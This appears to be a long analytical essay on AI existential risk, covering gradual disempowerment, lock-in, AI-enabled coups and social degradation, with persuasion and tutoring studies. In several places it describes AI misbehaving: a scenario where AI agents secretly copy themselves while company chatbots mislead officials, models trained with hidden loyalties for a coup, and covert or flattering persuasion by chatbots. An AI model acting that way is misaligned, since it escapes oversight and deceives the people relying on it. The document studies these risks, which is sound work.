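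Some governments might be unable to collect the money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country where a foreign multinational runs the AI systems, charges local firms a tax-deductible licence fee and books its profits abroad. Corporate tax reaches almost none of those profits. A robot tax is easy to administer but falls on the less profitable part of automation. A digital levy reaches the profits wherever the servers are. However, a government that depended on this levy might have to satisfy a few foreign companies, much as it now has to keep its workers productive.

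### Objections to the argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, points out that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Society would be very unequal, but some people would keep their power. The notes estimate that a scenario in which developers solve alignment but everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

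Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the comparison works only if AI systems own wealth themselves or control it for owners who have stopped paying attention. The objection therefore holds against the claim that all of humanity would lose power, at least if AI is well aligned. People who own no capital could still lose their influence without anyone deliberately seizing power.

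Aligned AI advisers might also warn people in time. Leaders could ask a truthful system whether their policies would make them lose control, and only a few governments and companies would have to cooperate to change course. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, answers that companies and states would have advisers too, and better ones. Someone who sues a large company today can sometimes outwit it, because human brains do the thinking on both sides. A cheap personal AI would probably lose to the most powerful system a company could buy. A company's AI systems could also share information and work towards one aim, while a million citizens' advisers would each serve a different person. Kulveit still wants people to have such advisers, but thinks people also need a state committed to empowering them.

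This explains how ordinary citizens could lose out, but presidents and chief executives would have the best advisers available. The notes describe one way even they might fail. In this scenario, about 20 leading companies compete, and systems that flatter users outsell truthful ones. Customers come to believe that AI systems should sometimes pursue their own aims, and they treat warnings as attacks on their way of life. Good advisers could not help leaders who had chosen not to hear the truth. But this scenario requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for many years. According to the notes, that is unlikely, because millions of AI systems working on alignment would probably either fix the problem or prove misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

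Voters would keep their formal powers. *How to Count AIs (2026)*, a legal paper on liability for AI agents, relies on people still being able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians depend on AI systems to draft laws and even to explain existing law. *Algorithmic A-Legality (2025)* argues that democracies already fail to hold economic power to account. If so, the vote is a weak defence, but ordinary people also have less control to lose than the disempowerment argument assumes. Pensions are some evidence that the vote does protect people. Many democracies pay large sums to retired people whose labour they no longer need, partly because retired people vote. But pensioners also have working relatives, and most workers expect to retire, so a population without jobs might have fewer such allies.

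Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In reality, people who expected to lose their livelihoods would organise, and their expectations could change events before the technology arrived, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička calls such a break from the gradual path a social singularity. It might stop the drift towards disempowerment or start a serious conflict.

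Resistance of this kind makes a smooth decline less likely, but a strike works only while employers need the strikers, so people have the most leverage early on, when the harm is hardest to see. This weakens the suggestion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that society can wait and deal with the problem as it emerges. Acting early is also hard. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies will try to evade rules that cost them a lot, and that countries that restrain AI may fall behind those that don't. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

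### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a single superintelligence that spreads its influence worldwide. An accumulative risk builds more slowly, as smaller disruptions from many AI systems leave society too weak to recover from a shock.

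She illustrates the second with an imaginary 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Criminals or a hostile state may have launched the attack, but it does so much damage because of everything that happened before it.

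Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment differ mainly in how they end. Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulative risk ends in visible collapse, whereas a disempowered society could remain rich and orderly.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread, but not that it would be permanent, since the world recovered. In her scenario, she says little about why survivors could never rebuild. The accumulative hypothesis is therefore more convincing as an account of global catastrophe than of existential catastrophe, and she also offers a weaker version limited to global catastrophe.

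The weaker version still has consequences for regulation. An inspector who assesses AI products one at a time might correctly conclude that none could cause a catastrophe alone, and still approve a collection of products that together could. Kasirzadeh recommends that bodies overseeing different sectors share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

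### Shared models and contagion

Many institutions can fail together because they rely on the same thing. Suppose 20 banks use AI to judge loans, and each model has a 5% chance of badly misjudging a new kind of loan. On average, one bank makes the mistake, however many different models the banks use. But the number of models makes an enormous difference to the chance that at least half of the banks make it at once:

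| Models in use | Average number of banks that fail | Chance that at least 10 fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 20, one for each bank | 1 | 1 in 88 million |
| 4, each used by 5 banks | 1 | 1.4% |
| 1, used by all 20 banks | 1 | 5% |

These figures assume that different models make independent mistakes. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so buying from several suppliers can give less protection than it seems to.

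Each bank may still have good reason to choose the popular model. If that model were wrong only 1% of the time, an average of 0.2 banks would fail instead of one, but the chance that all 20 failed together would be 1%. Each bank would be safer, but a banking crisis would be far more likely than with 20 separate models. No bank could see this from its own records, so a regulator has to look at the whole sector.

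Failures can also spread from one institution to another. Kasirzadeh describes how one AI system's faulty output can become another's input, and how a failed part of a power grid can shift its load onto other parts until they fail too. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. If R is below 1, a single initial failure leads on average to a total of:

1 + R + R² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

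The total is two failures when R is 0.5, five when it is 0.8, and 20 when it is 0.95. Once R reaches 1, the failures may continue until few institutions are left to fail. The formula simplifies by treating every institution as equally exposed, but it shows how gradual weakening can end in sudden collapse. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.65 adds less than one failure to the average incident, while the same increase from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 15. Officials who counted only the damage from past incidents would see little change until R was dangerously high.

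### AI and other catastrophic dangers

AI can also make a catastrophe more likely by changing dangers that existed before it. Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops about biosecurity, cybersecurity, nuclear weapons and military AI, uses a formula from national security:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is who might cause harm and what they can do, vulnerability is the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the resulting harm. The Federation warns that AI may increase all three at once. If it raised each by half, the total risk would be 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 times as high. Three agencies that each watched one factor would report increases of only 50%.

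In biology, a system that helps a researcher analyse data may also make harmful experiments easier. In cybersecurity, a system that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. These dangers can add to one another. A cyberattack on hospitals during an epidemic would increase deaths without making the disease more contagious.

Part of the nuclear danger is that AI may leave people less time to respond, as the Federation notes. Suppose two rival states, each afraid of reacting too slowly, install AI systems that analyse a missile warning in two minutes instead of 20. Each state then has to plan for an opponent that reacts faster. A false alarm that officers would once have had time to question could start a war, even though both systems worked as designed.

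The Federation accepts that its formula becomes less clear if people lose control of powerful AI, because weak oversight is then a vulnerability that also creates the threat. But most of these links do not depend on superintelligence, and they also matter if AI turns out to be what the Federation calls a "normal technology", powerful but manageable, that spreads through fallible institutions. For the most dangerous military and biological uses, the Federation recommends independent review, auditable records and tests of how well people and AI systems work together.

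### What people could observe in 2026

According to the disempowerment argument, AI will first replace human work and decisions, and institutions will then serve people less well. Most of the evidence so far concerns the first step.

The fastest change is at AI companies themselves. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. The estimate, from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, relies on ratings by the company's own models and covers work that people supervised. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

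These figures are good evidence that AI can quickly take over skilled work where firms have the money and motive to use it. They are weak evidence about society as a whole, because AI companies are the most eager adopters, and about control, because Anthropic's managers still decide what the research is for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found the same division in about 400,000 programming sessions. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

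That division may be shifting. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in a project. Its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Beyond research work, Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on a study of about 250,000 conversations, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found users who appeared to follow AI-written scripts word for word in personal decisions that depended on their values. In its feedback data, conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time, but the researchers could not say why. These findings are relevant to the argument's claim that people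 will hand over decisions willingly, though a person who takes bad advice can still ignore it next time.

The employment studies are mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. However, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the paper that put the gap at 16%, argue that AI is not the most plausible explanation.

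*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the effect at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people were leaving their jobs too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

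The United States and France are both still far from being able to do without human labour. The American and French results fit the early part of the argument, in which firms stop investing in people whose work they expect to automate, but they would also fit an ordinary shift in which young workers eventually find other jobs. Good employment figures cannot refute the argument either, because in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation, while people are still essential for the remaining tasks, and collapse only shortly before machines can do everything. Evidence on the second step would have to come from governments, for instance if those that relied less on taxing workers began to spend less on them or restrict their rights. No study cited here has tested that for AI, so the case for it still rests on evidence from rentier states and on reasoning about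 incentives.

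## Lock-in: when a mistake cannot be undone

People can recover from most failures if they notice them in time and still have the power to act. Lock-in takes that power away, so it can turn an ordinary mistake into an existential catastrophe.

### Why past regimes did not last

Queen Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass and punished people who stayed away from Anglican services. Rulers have often tried to make their beliefs permanent, and some have destroyed a rival belief. A thirteenth-century crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars in southern France, and by 1350 their sect had vanished from Europe. But most regimes eventually fell or changed. William MacAskill gives these examples in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and argues that advanced AI could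 remove the causes of such change.

One reason regimes change is that death forces even the strongest ruler to hand over power. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI system to closely imitate his personality. Copies could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and none would have died of old age. Medical advances could also let human rulers live indefinitely.

Values also drift because children rarely share all their parents' beliefs. But in future, most new minds may be AI systems with goals chosen by their designers, and parents may be able to choose some of their children's preferences. Adults might also alter their own minds; for example, a religious zealot could make his faith immune to any evidence.

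Kulveit and colleagues point out that a dictator needs police officers who are willing to fire on a crowd, which is partly why rebellions have worked. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that a regime could guarantee the loyalty of its AI supporters much more easily than that of its human ones. A regime that could design its citizens might not need to watch them, because nobody would want to rebel.

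In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky says he thinks military competition is the cause of change most likely to survive, since governments with advanced technology could still attack one another. This competition would end if one country or coalition dominated the world, or if defence became so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anybody. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found new weapons. MacAskill thinks a future advantage could last because inventors will eventually run out of major technologies to discover, but nobody knows how far away that point is.

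### How AI could enforce a constitution forever

MacAskill draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. They argue that AGI could preserve a set of values exactly, enforce them faithfully, and protect both the values and their enforcement from disruption.

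Suppose a dominant government wants to make its constitution permanent. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It makes all military and police machines obey the AGI's rulings. It stores copies of the original AGI in many places, so no single attack can destroy them all. The working systems will change as they learn, so the government regularly reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to the US Supreme Court summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

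Karnofsky cites informal notes by Riedel on why digital copies could make a society so stable. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and an annual check restores every copy to match the majority. A majority would be corrupted about once in 3,400 years with three copies, and about once in 2.3 billion years with eleven.

This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A persuasive argument about what the constitution means might change all of them at once. If such a shared failure had a chance of one in 10,000 each year, the arrangement would last at most 10,000 years on average, however many copies there were. Storing the original also doesn't ensure that its judgement will remain good. An AGI trained in 2040 would have to learn a great deal before it could settle a dispute about the technology of 2400, and by then it might no longer think like the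 original.

A regime would not need all these tools at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who can hold power for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. The survival formula for humanity also applies to a tyranny. If the chance of losing power is 10% in the first stage and halves in each later one, the regime has an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the chance stays at 10% per stage, the regime will eventually fall, but it has a 35% chance of lasting more than 10,000 years. The decisive mistake could therefore come well before anyone can build a permanent regime.

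### Values, institutions and power

Researchers disagree about what counts as lock-in. *What is lock-in* compares their definitions. Under an early one by Riedel, values are locked in if they are the unchanging values of an AGI that makes the world's highest-level decisions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later adopted a broader definition, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. This covers cases where society keeps changing. For example, if either the United States or China could come to dominate the world, the winner's victory could still affect the distant future, even though its government might later change beyond recognition. MacAskill notes that the broader definition has no sharp boundary because it does not specify how far the uncertainty must fall.

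Power, institutions and values can each become locked in without the others. A group may keep power permanently but change its mind about how to use it. Institutions may survive after everyone has stopped wanting them, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of an AI-enforced agreement that both parties come to regret. Values can outlast the institutions that first protected them. A two-term limit on presidents would prevent one person from keeping power, but it would do little about successive presidents who had learned from the same AI tutor never to question the same beliefs. MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than the survival of any ruler or regime.

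Values can become locked in even if nobody intends it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which developers trained advanced AI in the 1960s. The systems would have absorbed the moral defects of that time, and many people would have seen nothing wrong. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a smaller version of the problem, in which a personal assistant closely matches its user's preferences. The user comes to trust and rely on it more, and its growing influence then holds the user to the preferences it learned earlier. If the assistant also flatters the user, the user may not notice that it no longer matches their preferences. The modeled assistant does not update its picture of the user, so one that kept learning might cause less of the problem.

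### AI-enabled coups

Power could become locked in after a coup. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, which MacAskill summarises in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Solving alignment would not remove this danger, as *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* points out.

A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him instead of to the state. The proposed safeguard is firm rules that require AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, but coup leaders usually claim to be acting legally. If a president called an election fraudulent and ordered military robots to surround the parliament, the robots would need a way to decide whether the order was lawful. Instructions to obey the courts would not help if the president had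 already replaced the judges.

Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against, because a system that has them may behave perfectly until the coup. An executive at an AI company might secretly train a model to serve him, then sell it to the army. To prevent this, companies would need to test their models thoroughly and secure them well enough to limit what even senior executives can do to them. Armed forces could also buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier's systems have a 3% chance of containing a hidden loyalty, and plotters need two thirds of the army's AI. With one supplier, their chance of getting it is 3%. With three independent suppliers with equal shares, it is below 0.3%, although the chance that at least one supplier is compromised rises to almost 9%. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the loyal systems can stop the compromised ones.

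A small group could also take over without any disloyal machines if it had exclusive access to AI that was far better at strategy, cyberattacks or designing weapons. The safeguards are oversight by several branches of government and transparency about what the most advanced systems can do, so that outsiders can see a dangerous lead developing. Giving everyone the same systems would raise Nielsen's concern about cheap, catastrophic technologies, so it would be safer to give legislatures and courts controlled access.

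Hadshar also thinks power could become extremely concentrated without any coup. In an interview introduced by Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, she says that checks and balances evolved over centuries to suit human speeds and abilities. A government with a vast AI workforce might bypass them while elections continued as usual. Rules against coups would not cover this, because no single act would look like a coup.

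### Stability and optionality

Existential security depends on some lasting arrangements, because a world that abandoned its safety agreements every decade could hardly keep the risk low. But the same arrangements can protect a government from its opponents. MacAskill expects leaders to want widespread surveillance during very rapid AI progress, to stop people from making bioweapons. The surveillance might prevent a catastrophe, but it would also help those leaders stay in power for the next ten years, which could be long enough to reach lock-in escape velocity.

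A society that leaves every choice open can still end up locked in. Karnofsky observes that an open society can choose lock-in at any time and may then never get the chance to become open again. If each generation had a 2% chance of making an irreversible choice, a society would more likely than not have made one within 35 generations. To stay open, a society has to make some of its protections hard to remove. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in of values.

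The economist Robin Hanson quotes this passage in his review of the book, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), and replies that the proposed remedy could itself cause lock-in, because any authority strong enough to limit competition between countries and protect a long period of reflection could also impose its own values. He accepts that free competition might eventually make values converge too, but guesses that a central authority would do so much faster. His objection applies more strongly to a single AI-backed enforcer than to a treaty whose members can each refuse to renew it.

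### Locking in a process instead of an outcome

One response is to lock in a society's procedures for making decisions without locking in the decisions themselves. This is part of the appeal of viatopia, MacAskill's intermediate aim. People who disagree about religion or economics might still agree to protect free elections and open debate. An AGI could enforce such rules as faithfully as it could enforce an ideology.

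The choice of decision process can settle the outcome in advance. If AI systems had votes and anyone with enough computers could copy them, majority rule would favour whoever owned the most computers. A government that could design its citizens could win every election, even if the elections were fair. MacAskill describes a similar problem with dividing up other star systems. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. A process that keeps options open therefore needs rules about who takes part and how they form their opinions, and people may find it as hard to agree on those rules as on the outcomes.

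People must also be able to correct the process without being able to abolish it easily. For example, a constitution might allow any change that two thirds of voters approve in two votes held ten years apart. A leader could not use one crisis to end elections, but citizens who found a serious flaw in the constitution would have to live with it for a decade. A longer delay gives more protection against a temporary majority, but it also makes mistakes last longer.

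### Expiry dates

Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill similarly suggests that major new laws and institutions should end unless people renew them. He thinks such time limits are especially suitable for questions that nobody yet understands well, such as which rights to give AI systems and who may use resources in space. His main precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

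An expiry date helps prevent lock-in only if the renewal vote has a real chance of ending the law. If each vote had a 30% chance of ending a law, the law would have a 17% chance of surviving five votes, or 95 years under Jefferson's 19-year limit. If the people who benefited from the law controlled the votes and each vote had only a 1% chance of ending it, its chance of surviving would be 95%. Intelsat's members could bargain over the permanent terms because they still had something to offer one another. A country that had gained overwhelming power during the interim period might not need to bargain.

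MacAskill also suggests that a law could expire after a set amount of computing rather than a set number of years, so that the deadline would come sooner if AI sped up events. People might not be ready by then, however. *How long is the long reflection?*, a November 2026 article from Forethought, says in its summary that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming".

Expiry is also the wrong default for some protections. If a treaty against mirror bacteria lapsed because of an unrelated dispute, someone might use the gap to do permanent damage. It would be safer for emergency powers to end unless renewed, and for bans on irreversible acts to continue unless repealed after a review.

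### Distributed power

Another way to keep options open is to prevent any group from becoming strong enough to close them. MacAskill recommends that a coalition of countries develop superintelligence, or that a single country do so with power spread widely inside it. He also wants democratic allies of the United States to have a larger share of computing power and chip production, to give them bargaining power.

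By most ordinary measures, power is still fairly widely spread. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company earns even 1%. The supply of AI is much more concentrated. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. This is less alarming than if one organisation held all three positions, because cloud companies need Nvidia, Nvidia needs TSMC, and TSMC needs machines from the Netherlands, so each can obstruct the others. That protection would disappear if one government gained control of the whole chain.

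Distributed power can also lead to lock-in. Karnofsky describes a future in which no government dominates, but constant military competition fills the galaxy with the most aggressive and hard-working beings, regardless of what anyone would have preferred. If defence became much easier than attack, many independent powers could also survive forever, each with its own locked-in regime. Spreading power prevents one group from choosing for everyone else, but the groups still need a way to limit competition among themselves.

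### Why some lock-in may be desirable

Karnofsky finds lock-in frightening by default but accepts that permanent protection for human rights could be good. There is also a case for binding agreements that people can make only while they do not know who will benefit. Fin Moorhouse (2026), in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, compares these agreements to insurance, where a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract made before lightning strikes the house but not from one made afterwards.

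Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning a race to superintelligence and China has a 20% chance, and the winner will take everything. They could instead agree to split the benefits 80 to 20. Each country's expected share would stay the same, but neither would risk getting nothing. MacAskill thinks the United States should much prefer this agreement, because the total would be so large that the last fifth would matter far less than the rest. The agreement would work only if it bound the winner, who would otherwise have no selfish reason to honour it after winning.

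The version in Forethought's newsletter proposes requiring parties to show that they understood the deal, limiting the fraction of future resources they could stake, and providing a way to void deals that were clearly misconceived when made. The voiding rule is hard to get right, because a winner who wanted to keep everything would have an incentive to call the deal misconceived. The limit on stakes seems more dependable, because it leaves some resources for later generations, who never agreed to the deal, to control.

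### How long lock-in would last

Hanson doubts that immortality would make values stable. Companies, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a lot. Software does not age either, but programmers must keep changing it, and it gradually stops working well. He thinks only a single AI system that improved itself very suddenly and took over the world could impose stable values everywhere, which he considers unlikely. Even then, he expects a dominant power on Earth to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

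His examples show that a long life is not enough for lock-in, but they are weaker evidence against the arrangement that Finnveden and colleagues describe. Companies change as their staff, owners and competitors change, but a regime with stored copies, loyal machines and no rivals would not face those pressures. The need to interpret old values in new circumstances is a better reason for doubt, because it would remain however many copies the regime stored.

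Karnofsky calls his own argument for lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill is also not certain that lock-in will happen. His personal estimate, which no experiment could confirm, is that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

Governments do not need to settle whether a regime could last a billion years. A tyranny that fell after 1,000 years might not count as an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, if the survivors could still achieve most of what humanity might have achieved without it. But about 40 generations would have lived under it, and nobody outside the regime could have corrected how it handled any other danger during that time.

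## Social degradation: losing the ability to notice and correct

A gradual decline in shared knowledge, trust, skill and cohesion probably would not end civilization by itself. It matters for existential security because people can correct the other kinds of failure only if they notice them, agree on what is happening and act together.

### How a weaker society misses a correction

Suppose AI agents in a company's data centres have begun hiding copies of themselves, and the same data centres hold the records of 200 hospitals. The hospitals have good backups, so under the earlier calculation, officials should disconnect the data centres if the chance of a lethal attack is above 2%. An expert who read the network logs properly would estimate that chance at 10%.

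The company's junior analysts have always let an AI assistant summarise the logs, and the summary leaves out the odd traffic. One older engineer reads the originals and raises the alarm. To avoid losing customers, the company has its chatbots give journalists and officials dozens of reasons why the traffic is normal. Some are false, but nobody outside the company has time to check them all. The national safety agency supports the engineer, but messages forged in the agency's name circulated during the last election, and many citizens now assume that it works for one of the parties. Hospitals in two regions refuse to switch to paper unless the others go first. The minister puts the probability at 1% and waits for more evidence, and three weeks later the agents no longer need those data centres.

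The original failure was agentic, and every later decision was defensible given what the person making it knew. A society with more people who could read the logs, or with an agency that most citizens believed, might have disconnected the data centres in time.

Correcting a failure like this takes at least four steps. Someone has to notice it, others have to believe the warning, an authority has to have enough public trust to act, and people have to cooperate. If each step succeeds 95% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the correction fails 19% of the time. If that rate falls to 85%, the correction fails 48% of the time. Two and a half times as many cases would then go uncorrected, even if AI systems misbehaved no more often than before. The same decline would weaken a society's response to a banking crisis or an attempted coup, multiplying several risks at once.

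These numbers are invented, and the multiplier is inferred from how corrections work, not measured directly. Many corrections also skip some of the steps. For example, AISI stopped its misbehaving agents within an hour of the alert without needing a vote. Social degradation should matter most where a correction requires wide consent, such as a treaty, a tax on AI profits or a weeks-long shutdown.

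Many of the 386 technology experts surveyed by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) also feared that personalised persuasion and flattering AI-made content would destroy people's shared sense of reality and their ability to solve collective problems. About 45% thought people would be only a little resilient, or not at all, to the changes they expected from AI, while about half thought people would be somewhat to very resilient. Many also predicted that most people would accept AI's influence passively and so feel no need for resilience. These opinions may not represent those of experts in general, because the centre's executive summary does not describe how the respondents were chosen.

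### Why open persuasion works better than covert persuasion

In text conversations, AI already persuades people better than human experts do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after chatting with a human or an AI system. AI moved their opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the issues and had done about eight hours of paid research. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to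 raise money for the charity.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, debaters who had practised against it did as well as the AI. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted AI made about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners also had little sense of when they were hearing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. If that holds outside experiments, the accuracy of what people learn from persuasive AI will depend mainly on those who train and instruct it.

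The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation in which someone might try to change their minds. A company might prefer to influence the public unnoticed. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users quickly noticed. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a subtler approach.

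Researchers built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, then randomly assigned them to three groups for another eight weeks. In the first group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third groups used an ordinary chatbot, and the third also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

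Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and the covert chatbot by about 1, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Other results from the same project help explain the gap:

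| People compared | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to the covert chatbot | 0.034 |
| Those who actually received its argument | 0.068 |
| Those who received it, among users with an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Users asked to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to favour it | 0.17 |
| Everyone assigned to one open conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

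The chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and never with 40% of the group, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. This explains only part of the gap, since those who did receive the argument moved by just 0.068. Timing probably explains some of the rest, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas a covert remark might have come weeks before the final survey and its effect worn off. The 24-hour figure fits this explanation, although Velez and colleagues chose that comparison afterwards and warn against treating it as causal.

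Most of what remains is probably due to the weakness of the message. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in passing, using a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open one. Repetition did not make up for this. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard the argument over twice as often as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded by it.

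Covert persuasion also had a drawback for the provider, because users rated the persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, but users and outside auditors would then be more likely to notice. The experiment may still understate what a determined company could do, because the instruction was deliberately restrained and nobody had trained the model specifically to persuade. An effect of 1 point could also decide a close election.

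*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, there was no evidence that AI persuasion was working outside studies. This is reassuring about ordinary times, when few people discuss politics with a chatbot, but less so about a crisis. A voter or official who asks a chatbot whether to believe a warning has started the kind of long, focused conversation in which AI persuades best.

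### Learning and professional skill

A society also needs people who can tell when a machine is wrong. Three randomised trials of AI tutors, all reported in 2026, had very different results, partly because students used the tutors in very different ways.

The best result came from Sierra Leone, where teachers ran the lessons. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms. For eight weeks, half of the classrooms used Google's AI tutor in about half of their lessons, with students working in pairs and the teacher leading a discussion afterwards. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than those of the other classrooms, enough to move a median student to the 60th percentile, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and ran the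 exams. Stronger students gained more, and a student one standard deviation below average would have gained only an estimated 0.06 standard deviations. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that the share of students' questions to the tutor aimed at building skills rose from 68% in the first week to 90% in the last.

The gains were much smaller in Tennessee, where *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools for two years. Students who practised with an AI tutor in their remedial mathematics sessions gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as students gain from the same practice software without AI. Almost all of them tried the tutor, but the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

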